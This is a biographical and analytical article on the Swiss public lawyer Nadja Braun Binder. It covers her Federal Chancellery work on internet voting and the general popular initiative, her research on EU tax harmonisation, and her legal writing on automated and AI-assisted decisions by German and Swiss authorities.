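# Nadja Braun Binder: from the Swiss Federal Chancellery to public law at Basel

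## Law studies in Bern and ten years at the Swiss Federal Chancellery

Nadja Braun Binder is a Swiss public lawyer and a professor at the University of Basel, where she works mainly on the law of automated decisions by public authorities. She began her career in government, whereas law professors in the German-speaking countries usually hold only university posts on the way to a chair. From 2001 to 2011 she worked at the Federal Chancellery in Bern, the staff office of the Swiss government, and for part of that time she managed the federal internet voting project. Her early publications grew out of that job. The University of Basel's list of her writings, *Publikationen*, has everything up to 2010 under the name Nadja Braun.

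The Chancellery also runs federal elections and popular votes, a large task because Swiss citizens vote on constitutional amendments and laws several times a year. One of their two main instruments is the popular initiative, in which a committee of citizens proposes a change to the Constitution and has 18 months to collect 100,000 signatures. The communes certify the signatures, and the Chancellery checks that enough are valid. The cover of the *Handbuch zur Direkten Demokratie in der Schweiz und weltweit* by Kaufmann, Büchi and Braun (2009) has a photograph of signatures being delivered. Parliament can recommend that voters reject a fully drafted initiative, but it cannot change the text. To pass, the proposal needs what lawyers call a double majority, which is a majority of voters and a majority of the cantons, the 26 member states of the federation.

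A referendum, by contrast, lets voters reject something Parliament has already passed. Constitutional amendments go to a vote automatically. An ordinary law goes to a vote only if 50,000 citizens ask for one within 100 days, and then a simple majority of voters decides. Braun (2007), in *Gescheiterte allgemeine Volksinitiative*, dates the mandatory referendum on the Constitution to 1848, the optional referendum on laws to 1874 and the initiative for a partial change to the Constitution to 1891.

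### Education and posts

Braun Binder studied law at the University of Bern from 1995 to 2001. The ACE Network, an online network of election specialists, also mentions studies in Helsinki. She joined the Federal Chancellery in 2001 and earned two more degrees while working there. The University of Basel lists these as a doctorate at Bern (2001–2005, summa cum laude) under the public lawyer Andreas Kley and an executive MBA in public management at Salzburg (2005–2008).

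The thesis, *Stimmgeheimnis*, is a comparative and historical study of voting secrecy that also covers the law in force. One English page of the University of Basel gives the title as "Vocal secrecy", because the German *Stimme* means both "voice" and "vote". The subject was closely related to her work at the Swiss Federal Chancellery. Her section there issued *Ergänzende Dokumentation zum Bericht über die Pilotprojekte zu Vote électronique* (2006), a bibliography for the official evaluation of internet voting that lists the thesis and four of her papers.

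From 2001 to 2003 she worked as a lawyer on Vote électronique, the federal internet voting project. This was her first post at the Chancellery. From 2004 to 2007 she worked in the Political Rights Section, in effect the national election office, and in 2006 and 2007 she also managed Vote électronique. She headed the Chancellery's Legal Section from 2008 to 2011. According to the ACE Network profile, her duties at the Chancellery also included drafting comments on proposals before the Federal Council, the seven-member government, and serving as the Chancellery's data privacy adviser.

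### The legal problem of internet voting

In August 2000 the Federal Council told the Chancellery to find out whether citizens could vote over the internet from any device. In *Vote électronique*, Brändli and Braun (2003) explained the legal side of this task to other lawyers. The Swiss Constitution guarantees that voters form their will freely and that the result reflects it accurately. The authorities must therefore check that each person is entitled to vote and votes only once, but they must not be able to learn how that person voted.

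A polling station checks voters' identity and keeps their votes secret by separating the two steps. An official checks the voter's card at a table, and the voter then drops a ballot that doesn't identify them into a box, so nothing connects the voter to the vote. On the internet, the proof of identity and the vote travel over the same line to the same system, so software has to separate them. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Rapport sur les projets pilotes en matière de vote électronique* (2006), the federal data protection commissioner saw a further conflict, because the more thoroughly a system cuts the link between voter and vote, the harder it becomes to retrace what happened if someone disputes the result.

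Postal voting, which Switzerland introduced in 1994 according to Swissinfo (2005), had already loosened ballot secrecy. Officials cannot see whether someone voting at home fills in the ballot alone, so the state stopped enforcing secrecy at the moment of voting and left it to the voter. A parliamentary committee asked that the rules for postal voting guide the assessment of internet voting's risks, and the Swiss Federal Council made postal voting its benchmark, so internet voting never had to match the secrecy of the polling booth. Braun Binder wrote a 2004 article on Swiss experience with postal and internet voting.

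Brändli and Braun applied this standard by comparing electronic votes with postal ones. They conceded that someone might intercept single electronic votes or crack single passwords, and likened this to the theft of a postbag. Paper votes can also burn or vanish, and a few lost ballots do not endanger a result. Encryption had to rule out the systematic and unnoticed alteration of votes in transit. The argument is sensible for votes travelling between the voter's computer and the server, but the computer itself is more vulnerable. While a thief can take one postbag at a time, malicious software can run on thousands of private machines that no election office may inspect, and change votes before they are encrypted.

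Kley, her doctoral supervisor, was among the doubters. The Swiss Federal Council cites his work for the objections that only specialists can follow an electronic count and that this may weaken voters' trust.

The legal basis for internet voting trials came into force on 1 January 2003 and let the Federal Council approve them for limited places, dates and ballot questions. An ordinance required the system to encrypt each vote from the start of transmission until it arrived in anonymous form. Voters had to be able to correct or cancel their votes until they pressed send, no vote could be lost in a system failure, and representatives of the voters had to have access to the count. The ordinance also covered pop-up advertising during voting.

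This level of detail was a response to problems with a federal vote on asylum law in November 2002. The result was extremely close, and it emerged that many places had weighed the ballot papers on precision scales instead of counting them. Nobody had approved the method, and the Chancellery had to advise all cantons to recount by hand. Brändli and Braun concluded that the law must define any technical aid from the outset. The new rules still covered only trials, and Braun (2004) told the legislator that a general introduction would need a new legal basis.

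### The pilots in Geneva, Neuchâtel and Zurich

The cantons run federal votes, so the Chancellery needed them for its trials. It picked three that differed in useful ways. Geneva already had a central register of persons, Zurich's 171 communes each had their own voter register, and Neuchâtel wanted to build voting into a general online portal for dealing with the authorities. Together they held five trials at federal votes in 2004 and 2005.

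Geneva started first and modelled its online voting system as closely as it could on postal voting. The voter typed a 16-digit number from the voting card, filled in the electronic ballot and saw a summary of the choices. To confirm, the voter entered a date of birth, a commune of origin and a six-digit code hidden under a scratch-off film. Anyone who came to a polling station with a scratched card had to wait while officials checked whether they had already voted online. To protect secrecy, Geneva kept identities and ballots in two unlinked databases and shuffled the ballots before opening them, so that nobody could match their order to the list of people who had voted.

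The first binding online vote was in January 2003 in the village of Anières, which had 1,162 eligible voters. The first federal one followed in September 2004, when 2,723 of some 22,000 eligible voters in four communes voted online, as Swissinfo reported. A second federal vote in November 2004 was open to 40,000 people, and a cantonal vote in April 2005 to 88,000. More than a third of voters in the first two communal trials chose the internet, but the share settled between 22% and 25% in later trials.

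In Neuchâtel, voters first had to sign up for the online counter and have their signature certified in person. This kept the number of users small, but those who signed up were keen to vote online. In September 2005, 1,178 people did so, or 68% of those able to vote online. In November, 1,345 did, casting 2.5% of all votes in the canton. After the count, voters could check that their vote had been received by looking up a receipt number in a published list, which did not reveal how they had voted.

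In a mock vote in Neuchâtel in March 2005, auditors hired by the canton and the Chancellery changed the votes from 20 test accounts before they were encrypted, a kind of attack that the postbag comparison does not cover. The canton repaired the system, and in a retest with 420 votes in April, the auditors found that the vulnerabilities had been fixed.

Zurich deleted all personal data from its electronic register after printing the voting cards. It also offered voting by text message. To keep those votes secret, voters sent short codes from a personal table on the card instead of "yes" or "no". In Bülach in October 2005, 1,006 people voted by internet and 455 by phone, together 37% of those who voted. At the federal vote that November, in three communes with 16,726 eligible voters, 1,397 of the 6,310 people who voted did so electronically, including 243 by text message.

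In *Swiss E-voting pilot projects*, Braun and Brändli (2006) presented the evaluation at a conference in Bregenz, Austria, that August. They had looked at turnout, security and cost, and concluded that internet voting was feasible in Switzerland. The conclusion is fair for trials of this size, because the official ballots ran without a breakdown. It came from people close to the project, though, as Braun Binder was managing it that year. Outside firms had audited all three systems, but the security reports and technical files stayed confidential, so only the authorities and their contractors could check the finding.

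The government estimated the net cost of a national system over ten years at between 37.9 million and almost 400 million francs, depending on how many systems the cantons built. It decided to extend the trials in stages, with no more than 10% of the federal electorate taking part at once.

In 2003, Brändli and Braun thought internet voting might be part of everyday politics from 2010. Swiss Post, by then a supplier of an internet voting system, published its source code in 2019. Outsiders found serious flaws, and the company withdrew the system it had in use (SwissCommunity, *Notes from the Federal Palace*, 2019). Internet voting is still a trial in 2026, under a list of security measures that the Swiss Federal Chancellery and the cantons keep under review. Swissinfo put the number of eligible voters in the resumed trials at 65,000, or 1.2% of the electorate.

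### The general popular initiative

On 31 May 2006, the day it adopted the internet voting report, the Federal Council also sent Parliament a bill to implement the general popular initiative, a new political right that voters and cantons had clearly approved in February 2003. A Swiss initiative can change the Constitution but not a statute, so a group that wants a lower speed limit in residential streets has to propose a constitutional article. Under the new right, 100,000 citizens could instead propose a general aim, and Parliament would write the text and decide whether it belonged in the Constitution or in a statute.

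*Auf dem Weg zur Umsetzung der allgemeinen Volksinitiative* (Braun, 2006) describes the procedure. The government had nine months to give its opinion, and Parliament had nine more to agree or refuse. If Parliament agreed, the government had 15 months to draft the text and Parliament had 24 to pass it, for a total of four years and nine months. If Parliament refused, the people voted on the initiative's aim, and drafting began if they approved it. A committee that thought Parliament had not followed the aim of its initiative could go to the Federal Supreme Court, which could send the text back.

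Most of the complexity came from a constitutional requirement that an initiative the people had accepted must not fail because the two chambers of Parliament disagreed. The chambers have equal powers, so the bill had to cover the case where each passed its own version. Both versions then went to the voters with a tie-break question. With counter-proposals and the choice between Constitution and statute, the government counted 12 voting situations.

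Braun Binder doubted that anyone would use the procedure, because a committee could launch an ordinary initiative with the same 100,000 signatures, and Parliament could not change the text of an ordinary initiative. She was a civil servant writing about her own government's bill, and the article includes a note that the opinion is hers alone.

Parliament came to much the same view. The National Council declined to take up the bill, and the Council of States did the same on 19 March 2007. Opponents called the new right a paper tiger, objected to the role of the court and repeated the point that it required as many signatures as a constitutional initiative. Supporters replied that the people had already approved the right and that most of these objections had been known before the vote. The responsible committees of both chambers had already agreed, in September and October 2006, to start repealing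 the constitutional article. Repeal required another popular vote, and voters and cantons approved it in September 2009.

In her 2007 article Braun asked whether the failure meant that Swiss political rights cannot be reformed at all. She concluded that they can, but advised reformers to check any new proposal first against the balance between federalism, the two chambers, the separation of powers and popular rights. The reforms that had succeeded since 1891 were "fine-tuning" that left this balance alone, such as referendums on treaties, the voting age of 18 and the rule that lets people vote yes to both an initiative and its counter-proposal. Attempts to change the system, such as the initiative for statutes rejected in 1872 and 1961, had failed. That initiative would have let campaigners present a constitutional matter as a mere law and so avoid needing a majority of cantons.

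This is useful as a warning but less reliable as a law of Swiss politics. She noted that plenty of fine-tuning had failed too, such as a referendum on arms spending in 1987. She also counts votes for women, which roughly doubled the electorate in 1971, as fine-tuning, which suggests that the label depends partly on knowing how each reform turned out. The general popular initiative only partly fits the pattern. She classed it as a change of system, yet voters accepted it, and it failed later, when the procedure for it had to be written.

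## Speyer and Zurich: the habilitation and the first work on automated administration

After leaving the Federal Chancellery in 2011, Braun Binder moved to Speyer in south-western Germany. The German University of Administrative Sciences there awards the habilitation, the second major thesis and examination that traditionally qualifies a scholar for a professorship in German-speaking countries. She was a research officer at a separate institution in Speyer, the German Research Institute for Public Administration, from 2012 to 2017, according to the University of Basel, although the author's note in her habilitation thesis gives 2011 as the start. In 2014 and 2015 she also worked at the University of Administrative Sciences, at the chair of the public and tax lawyer Joachim Wieland.

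Wieland supervised the thesis, and the administrative lawyer Jan Ziekow wrote the second report on it. Braun Binder wrote much of the thesis at the Institute, in a project on EU tax policy funded by the Leibniz Association, a German federation of research institutes. Political scientists in Mannheim worked on the same theme. One of their questions, according to MZES's *Tax Policy in the EU in an Environment of New Fiscal Institutions*, was whether power over taxes was shifting from politicians to the European Commission.

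### Harmonising taxes under a national veto

EU governments closely guard their control over direct taxes, which are taxes on income and profits. The EU treaties contain no express power to align these taxes, so the EU relies on a general provision, Article 115 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It lets the Council of national governments align laws that affect the internal market, but only if every government agrees. In *Rechtsangleichung in der EU im Bereich der direkten Steuern* (2017), Braun Binder asked which legal instruments the EU has for this task and how they work together.

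Legislation had produced only a few directives, on cross-border mergers, on dividends that subsidiaries pay to parent companies, and on interest and royalties between associated companies. The pace picked up after 2012, and in July 2016 the Council adopted a directive against tax avoidance in what she called a surprisingly short procedure.

The Court of Justice had been more active. In 1986 it first applied the rules on free movement to direct taxes, and it has held since that states keep their power to tax but must respect EU law when they use it. Braun Binder counted 263 judgments on direct taxes up to 14 July 2016, 241 of them on free movement or general principles of law. Over time the Court also accepted more justifications for national rules, which slowed the process. The Commission can also use the ban on state aid to prohibit tax breaks that favour particular companies.

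Since the 1990s the Commission has also used soft law, meaning recommendations, communications and codes of conduct that are not legally binding but influence behaviour. Braun Binder described several ways such texts can still have binding effects. The Commission may limit its own discretion by announcing how it will exercise that discretion, and the Court of Justice may take the text into account. National courts may have to consult it when interpreting national law that implements it. Governments can also commit themselves politically, as they did in 1997 with a code of conduct on business taxation.

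These effects only partly bypass the unanimity rule. A state that ignores a recommendation has no implementing law for its courts to interpret, and no court can enforce a political promise. Soft law has more force in state aid, where the Commission can follow its announcements with binding decisions.

Scholars usually divided the field into positive harmonisation, in which the EU sets a common standard, and negative harmonisation, in which treaty prohibitions rule out certain national taxes. German-language writers mentioned soft law at most in passing. Braun Binder treated it as a separate category and proposed dividing harmonisation by the body that acts, into legislative, judicial and executive harmonisation. This makes the Commission's role easier to see. In the older scheme, the Commission's soft law falls into both categories, because it includes recommendations on common standards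 and notices on state aid. She also discussed drawbacks of her scheme and left open whether the EU needs more harmonisation.

### The German reform of 2016

By then she had started writing about digital government, with a 2015 chapter on the electronic publication of German laws. From 2016 to 2017 she coordinated the Research Institute's programme area on the transformation of the state in times of digitalisation. A German tax reform in 2016 brought her two subjects together.

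German authorities had automated routine mass procedures since the 1960s, and the Administrative Procedure Act of 1976 already mentioned decisions issued with the help of automatic devices. The Taxation Modernisation Act of 18 July 2016, in force since January 2017, allowed fully automated decisions, in which no human assesses the facts or decides the outcome. The act was mainly about taxes, but it changed the law for nearly every German authority. Germany has three codes of administrative procedure, for taxes, for social benefits and for everything else, and the legislature tries to keep them consistent. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026) explain in *Germany* that the legislature therefore extended the provision for fully automated decisions from the tax code to the other two.

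The University of Basel lists four 2016 articles by Braun Binder on these changes, one in a tax journal and three in journals of administrative law. Three of the four deal at least partly with how an authority delivers a decision online. The time limit for an objection runs from delivery, so both sides need to know exactly when a decision was delivered.

An automated tax assessment starts when the taxpayer files an electronic return through the authorities' ELSTER system. The taxpayer can use a special section of the form to ask for an official to look at the case. The return then passes through a filter that the law calls a risk management system. Returns in which the filter finds something unusual go to an official, as do some selected at random. For the rest, software works out the tax from the return and data the tax office already holds, and issues the assessment.

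The office can then put the notice on a portal for the taxpayer to download. The reform put similar rules on online delivery into all three codes. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the citizen must consent and can withdraw consent at any time. A decision counts as delivered on the day after the download. If the citizen does not download it within ten days, it counts as undelivered, and the authority can try again online or in another way. The rule concerns only delivery, so it also applies to decisions written by an official.

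### Why discretion stays with officials

Section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code lets tax offices make, correct, amend or revoke assessments "exclusively by automated means", provided that nothing about the case calls for an official. Tax offices need no further permission. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act covers all kinds of administrative decisions, but it allows automation only if a specific legal provision permits it for that type of decision and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation.

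An authority has discretion when the law leaves it a choice, for example whether to order the demolition of a building put up without a permit. It has a margin of appreciation when the courts largely accept its judgement on whether a condition is met, as they do with exam marks. In both cases the law relies on someone to consider the particular circumstances. The software that authorities use for decisions mostly applies rules fixed in advance, so it would settle beforehand what the law left open. According to Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, scholars read the provision as limiting automation to situations that computers can handle easily and courts can review in full. Kastner, Egbert and Mölders, in *Algorithmen im Recht*, cite Braun Binder's 2016 work for the claim that German law rules out full automation where an authority has discretion.

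The rule is clear, but it does not quite match what makes a decision hard to automate. German courts treat whether there is a "prevailing public interest" in something as a question with one correct answer, so it involves no discretion, but simple software cannot answer it. Conversely, an authority that formally has discretion sometimes has only one lawful option, and some scholars would allow automation in such cases. The tax and social codes avoid this difficulty because their only test is whether the case needs an official. That test can adapt as technology changes, but it leaves more of the judgement to the authority, whereas under section 35a the legislature chooses which procedures are suitable.

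Braun Binder drew a related contrast in a 2019 chapter that Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer cite. The Fiscal Code covers the automation of one specific act, the tax assessment, while the other two codes deal with administrative decisions in general. Section 35a does little to constrain the legislature, because a later statute on a particular subject can depart from it, so its limits serve mostly as a warning to lawmakers.

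Ziekow discussed a more basic doubt in 2018. Lawyers traditionally understand an administrative decision as an expression of the authority's will, and it's hard to say whose will a computer expresses. German law had already relaxed the traditional view. In some fields, a permit takes effect automatically if the authority doesn't answer in time, and scholars class traffic lights as automated orders to the public.

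### The secret risk filter

German authorities must establish the facts themselves, including facts that help the citizen. A procedure without officials puts this duty at risk, so the reform added a sentence to section 24 of the Administrative Procedure Act. Under it, an authority that automates its decisions must still consider relevant statements by the citizen that the software would not pick up. *Vollautomatisierte Verwaltungsakte im deutschen Recht* treats this as clarifying a duty that already applied.

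Tax law relies mainly on a risk filter for this, and section 88(5) of the Fiscal Code sets minimum requirements for it. The authorities must randomly select enough returns for officials to check in full. Officials must also examine the returns that the filter flags, and they must be able to select others themselves. The authorities must regularly review whether the filter works. They must also take the cost of checking into account, so they need not investigate every doubt.

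In *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation*, Braun Binder (2020) argued that the greatest challenge in using AI to filter tax returns is controlling it. The tax authorities keep the technical details secret, with good reason, because anyone who knew the criteria could write a return that avoids them. She therefore had to infer how the filters work. She thought that they presumably used AI, and noted that the government, in its explanation of the bill, expected them to do more than plausibility checks. Her main concern was machine learning, in which software derives its criteria from past data. If those data contain mistakes or a bias, the filter may reproduce them, and there is no written rule for a lawyer to object to.

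Her examples of what can go wrong came from outside tax law. One was COMPAS, a risk assessment for US courts with a 137-item questionnaire. She cited both a well-known investigation of it and a critique of that investigation. Another was a study that found commercial image recognition programs identified the gender of light-skinned men more accurately than that of women or people with darker skin.

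Because of this secrecy, a taxpayer whose return the filter picks out every year cannot find out why. EU data protection law normally gives people a right to know which data an authority processes about them and for what purpose. Braun Binder pointed out that section 32c of the Fiscal Code blocks requests for this information when they concern the risk filter.

The comparison with COMPAS is a little strained. A defendant with a high score can lose their freedom, whereas an official looks more closely at a flagged tax return, and the taxpayer can still contest the assessment. The claim that the German filters learn from data also remained a guess. *Die Finanzverwaltung und ihre Algorithmen* (Feldhaus 2024), a book on the legal limits of such filters, covers both rule-based and learning systems.

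The returns that the filter lets through may be the bigger problem. A system built to prevent tax evasion may not stop a return in which someone has forgotten to claim a deduction, although the duty to investigate covers that mistake too. As long as the criteria are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the filter is designed to catch such mistakes.

### German law in 2026

Almost ten years after the reform, full automation is still rare outside the tax offices. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer name only two practical examples under section 35a, vehicle registration and notices for the broadcasting fee. Seven of the 16 German states have copied the section into their own procedural laws. Bavaria departed from it in 2022 by dropping the ban on discretion. Its authorities must instead check their decision-making algorithms regularly and offer people advice and a hearing without a computer. Scholars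 mostly think that a decision automated without the necessary legal basis is unlawful but remains in effect until someone challenges it. If the decision also involved discretion, it may be void from the start.

Tax offices have meanwhile added other tools. The University of Antwerp's *State of use of AI tax systems* lists a virtual assistant and software that nudges taxpayers, and German law has no specific rules for either. The Bundestag amended the Administrative Procedure Act again on 21 May 2026, but the part described in the government's progress report on modernising the state (Bundesregierung, 2026) concerns paperwork, replacing the stricter written form with simple text.

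Most of the growth has been in automated decision support, software that prepares or recommends a decision for a human to make. Section 35a does not apply to it. In July 2026 the federal cabinet backed using AI to process asylum, visa and residence applications, with a human making the final decision, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Bundeskabinett* (2026). An asylum decision affects a person far more than a broadcasting fee does, yet the legal hurdle is lower as long as an official signs the decision.

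That signature may count for less in future. People tend to trust a computer's recommendation too much. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that a credit score is an automated decision if banks rely heavily on it when they refuse a loan. The case concerned private companies. If courts apply the same reasoning to public authorities, the rules on automation will also cover decisions by an official who always follows the software. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report the objection that this test is hard to apply, because a citizen would have to show how much the software influenced the official.

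### Assistant professor in Zurich and Aarau

In 2017, the year she completed her habilitation, Braun Binder returned to Switzerland as an assistant professor of public law with a special focus on European democracy, a joint post at the University of Zurich's law faculty and the Centre for Democracy Aarau. The post suited her earlier work, which she had kept up. In Speyer she had written about collecting signatures for initiatives online, and in 2014 she and two co-authors wrote a legal opinion on campaign donations and spending limits in direct democracy for the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation.

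In 2019 she and Anna Vegh published two articles on the European Citizens' Initiative, through which a million EU citizens can ask the Commission to propose a law. The European initiative is much weaker than the Swiss one she had dealt with at the Federal Chancellery, because the Commission can decline and no popular vote follows. With Robert Krimmer and two other colleagues, she compared how Norway, Estonia and Switzerland had introduced electronic voting. She also co-edited the *Jahrbuch für direkte Demokratie*, a yearbook on direct democracy, from the volume for 2017 onward.

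She also kept working on automation, which she had taken up in Speyer. In 2018 she published a chapter on algorithms as a tool of government regulation in a volume that Wieland co-edited. In 2019 she wrote about AI and automated decisions in public administration for the *Schweizerische Juristen-Zeitung*, a Swiss law journal.

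## The Basel professorship and her argument about AI in Swiss administration

Braun Binder joined the law faculty in Basel in August 2019 as a tenure-track assistant professor of public law. Her article for the *Schweizerische Juristen-Zeitung* came out around the same time. The University of Basel lists her as an associate professor from August 2021. Swiss politicians had just taken up the subject of her article when it appeared. In September 2018, the parliamentary group of the FDP, a liberal party, had asked the Federal Council to examine how automation and AI could make the federal administration more efficient.

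Braun Binder (2019), in *Künstliche Intelligenz und automatisierte Entscheidungen in der öffentlichen Verwaltung*, assumed that Swiss authorities would come to use AI and listed the legal questions this would raise. She limited her discussion to machine learning, where it may be impossible to predict a result or reconstruct it afterwards. She left out ordinary programs that follow fixed rules. She also excluded "strong AI", meaning systems that match or surpass human intelligence and act on their own initiative, because it had no practical relevance at the time.

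As far as she could tell, this definition excluded every system she found in use with Swiss police and prison services. Precobs, which several cantons used or were testing to predict burglaries, worked with if-then rules. Prison services in German-speaking Switzerland used a screening tool that sorted offenders into three risk categories based on their criminal records. She found no sign of AI in that tool or in DyRiAS, a program that assesses how dangerous a person may be and had apparently cast suspicion on the wrong person in two out of three cases. Her examples of AI therefore came from abroad. DyRiAS suggests that the definition is too narrow for some of her purposes, since a program with fixed rules can also mislead the official who relies on it.

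She named four problems that arise whatever an authority uses AI for: giving reasons, the training data, the processing of personal data, and the right to be heard.

### Reasons for a result that nobody can retrace

Article 29(2) of the Swiss Constitution guarantees the right to be heard. A person may speak before an authority decides and must receive reasons for the decision. Without those reasons, it is hard to write a sensible appeal. If a learning system made the decision or prepared much of it, the authority may not know how the system reached its result.

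David Rechsteiner, who wrote about automated decisions in 2018, doubted that an authority could still give adequate reasons in such a case. Stephan Meyer was more confident. Officials do not have to describe every thought behind a decision, so he saw no need to describe every step inside a machine. He thought adequate reasons depended on whether AI would become able to present its decisions in a form that meets the legal standard. Braun Binder noted that researchers were working on more transparent systems, but thought it was too early to say whether these would satisfy the law.

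She looked more closely at a third arrangement, in which AI prepares a decision and a human takes it. She argued that the human must be able to state the main grounds for the decision, even if they cannot explain how the software works. Drawing on the lawyer Mario Martini, she wrote that when a decision may affect other people in a similar way, the authority should at least disclose which comparison group the algorithm put the person concerned in and make clear which individual circumstances were decisive. In her view, the duty to give reasons should not be relaxed just because machine learning is hard to follow.

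This seems right, because the person affected needs the reasons just as much whichever tool the authority used. In practice, though, an official can follow an unexplained recommendation and then write grounds that sound adequate but had nothing to do with the decision. A court would then be reviewing an explanation written after the fact. Officials did this long before computers, but software that doesn't explain its recommendations makes it much more tempting.

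### Accurate data and unequal results

The second problem is the data a system learns from. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained one image recognition program on ordinary material and another on material from the darknet, a hidden part of the internet. Where the first recognised birds or flowers, the second described only violence.

Braun Binder also saw a problem with algorithms that use accurate data, and her example was the Austrian employment service. In 2019 it began using an algorithm to sort job seekers into groups with good, middling and poor prospects. From 2020 it wanted to spend most of its resources on the middle group, where it expected those resources to have the most effect. According to Braun Binder, the algorithm rated women's prospects as poor across the board, and mothers' prospects as even poorer. The data correctly reflected the structural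 disadvantages women face at work, but she argued that an agency that follows such ratings perpetuates those disadvantages or makes them worse.

A woman loses support if a lower rating moves her from the middle group to the bottom, but gains it if the rating moves her from the top group to the middle. Part of the problem was therefore the service's choice of whom to help, which it could have changed without changing the algorithm.

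Removing the sensitive characteristic from the data may not be enough either. The questionnaire for COMPAS, the risk assessment for US courts, had no question about skin colour, yet the well-known investigation found that the system rated Black offenders as higher risk than white ones. Braun Binder called these ratings demonstrably wrong, but her own account of the debate does not support so firm a claim. She cited the critique of the investigation in a footnote and reported that scholars disagreed about whether the system was at fault or had inevitably absorbed unequal policing and prosecution from its data. Postcodes can have a similar effect. In a segregated city, they may match ethnicity so closely that a program predicting only *where* crimes will happen still sends more patrols to minority districts.

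Swiss data protection law already required anyone who processed personal data to make sure they were correct. Braun Binder argued that the state should also ensure that training data are complete, up to date and sufficiently differentiated, even when they do not concern any particular person. Because authorities often buy software, they would have to check during procurement how the manufacturer trains it. For any bias that remained, she pointed to proposals for tests with dummy data, algorithms that monitor other algorithms, and regular audits. Such checks would have revealed the pattern in Austria, but somebody would still have had to decide whether it was acceptable.

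### Hearing people before a computer decides

Her third problem was personal data, where she started from two existing rules. The state needs a legal basis to process such data, and it may use them only for the purpose that it stated when collecting them, that was clear from the circumstances or that a law provides for. An authority therefore cannot simply connect its databases and let a learning system search them. In practice, though, people often do not know which data an authority holds about them or feeds into such a system.

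The last problem is that the right to be heard also includes a chance to speak before the decision, which a person loses if software issues it immediately. Rechsteiner proposed allowing full automation in principle only where the authority grants the person's request, with an exception for procedures in which the person can object and have the same authority review the case. As an alternative, Braun Binder suggested a free-text field in electronic applications, referring to her German work of 2016 for the idea. Any entry would send the case to an official, who would have to take what the person wrote into account.

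The text field is easy to add and makes sense for tax returns and other applications. When the authority opens the case itself, for example to reclaim a benefit, the person has not filled in a form, so the field does not help.

### Draft Article 19 of the Data Protection Act

Parliament was revising the Data Protection Act at the time. Article 19 of the government's draft of September 2017 dealt with decisions based exclusively on automated processing. It covered companies as well as federal authorities.

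A federal authority would have to label such a decision. On request, the person affected would also have the right to present a point of view and to have a human review the decision. The government's draft withheld these two rights whenever the person could appeal. The version the National Council adopted in September 2019 withheld them only where Article 30(2) of the Administrative Procedure Act already lets an authority decide without a prior hearing. This applies, for instance, if the authority grants a request in full or if the person can lodge an objection afterwards.

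In her 2019 article, Braun Binder strongly supported labelling. She argued that only a label gives people the chance to question a decision with the peculiarities of machine learning in mind. She regarded this as a minimum and thought the label should also identify the data the system had used. She also thought authorities should have to label decisions that software had merely recommended.

A few months later she was much less impressed by the draft. In *Automatisierte Entscheidungen*, an article based on two talks from the autumn of 2019, Braun Binder (2020) compared it with people's existing rights in federal administrative procedure and concluded that it gave them nothing new. Article 30(1) of the Administrative Procedure Act requires an authority to hear people before it decides, so they could already present their point of view. She treated review by a human as one way of making that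 point of view count, and the label as only a means of securing the right to be heard. The Federal Council had said much the same in 2003 about an earlier proposal for a duty to inform, which Parliament dropped.

The argument works for the chance to present a point of view. It is weaker on human review, because a duty to hear someone does not obviously require a human to do it. Once software can process written comments, an authority could say it had heard a person even though no official had read them, so an express right to human review would add protection.

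She also conceded that a label might add something when the law requires no prior hearing. This concession is bigger than it looks because those cases include decisions open to objection. Someone deciding whether to object would want to know that no official has looked at the file, as she had more or less argued in 2019.

She thought the draft would, at worst, create legal uncertainty. An authority might forget the label, and the appeal deadline might pass. If the missing label made the data processing unlawful, the person affected might use data protection law to demand that the authority undo the consequences. It was unclear whether the authority would then have to revoke a final decision. Simon Roth, who also wrote about the draft, had raised this problem in 2017.

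Her criticism of the preparatory work is harder to answer. The government justified the new article by saying that technology would make such decisions more frequent, but did not explain which difficulties they would cause. With the revision, it proposed amending seven other statutes, on customs, the heavy vehicle charge, taxes on tobacco, beer and mineral oil, and military and accident insurance. Several of these amendments were to permit automated decisions just by referring to Article 19. She contrasted this with Germany, where tax automation had led to a thorough debate and to rules in all three procedural codes. In Switzerland nobody had examined how an authority would establish the facts without officials, or whether software may make discretionary decisions, which the amendments on accident and military insurance could in theory cover.

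She later wrote about these gaps. The University of Basel lists two further articles of hers from 2020, one on the duty to establish the facts as a challenge for fully automated procedures. In the title of the other, she changes the statutory definition of an administrative decision, replacing orders by authorities with orders by machines, and asks whether this is a dystopia or the future routine. Braun Binder returned to the duty to establish the facts in *Algorithmisch überprüfte Steuererklärung im ordentlichen gemischten Veranlagungsverfahren* (Braun Binder and Obrecht, 2023), which examines automated checks of Swiss tax returns.

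### Decision support and the public register

She objected to draft Article 19 mainly because it missed the systems people were worried about. The article applied only if no human took part, so it would not have covered COMPAS, which gives judges a recommendation, or crime forecasts, which police officers decide how to use. Braun Binder thought the law should help these decision-makers reach comprehensible and non-discriminatory results. That is difficult when predictions are based on correlations. COMPAS assigns people to groups instead of analysing them individually, and nobody can tell why a person ended up in a particular group. An official relying on such a system could hardly meet the minimum standard for giving reasons that she had set in 2019.

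The history of the European rules supports her. The European Union had restricted fully automated decisions since a 1995 directive. She found that the drafters, in explaining their proposal, feared a computer's result would look so objective that a human decision-maker might give it too much weight. She took this as evidence that they considered human decisions superior in principle. But the drafters were describing people who rely too much on a computer, and a rule that covers only decisions made without people cannot prevent that.

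She ended the article by outlining what a better law might contain, and credited the ideas to the report of a September 2019 workshop held by the Centre for Information Technology, Society, and Law in Zurich. Every authority that uses automated decision support in dealing with individuals would have to enter the system in a special register. The entry would state the system's purpose, explain the model's logic and name whoever designed it. The authority would also have to inform each person affected by a decision that relied on such support. Anyone who wanted to challenge such a decision could request all the relevant information.

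She also warned that authorities must not use these systems in a way that shifts the job of checking whether the state acts lawfully from the state to its citizens. Her proposals would only partly prevent this. A register and a right to information mainly help people who have the time and knowledge to use them, and a job seeker with a bad rating often has neither. The audits and technical checks from her 2019 article address this concern better, because the authority would have to carry them out whether or not anyone complained.

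### The law since September 2023

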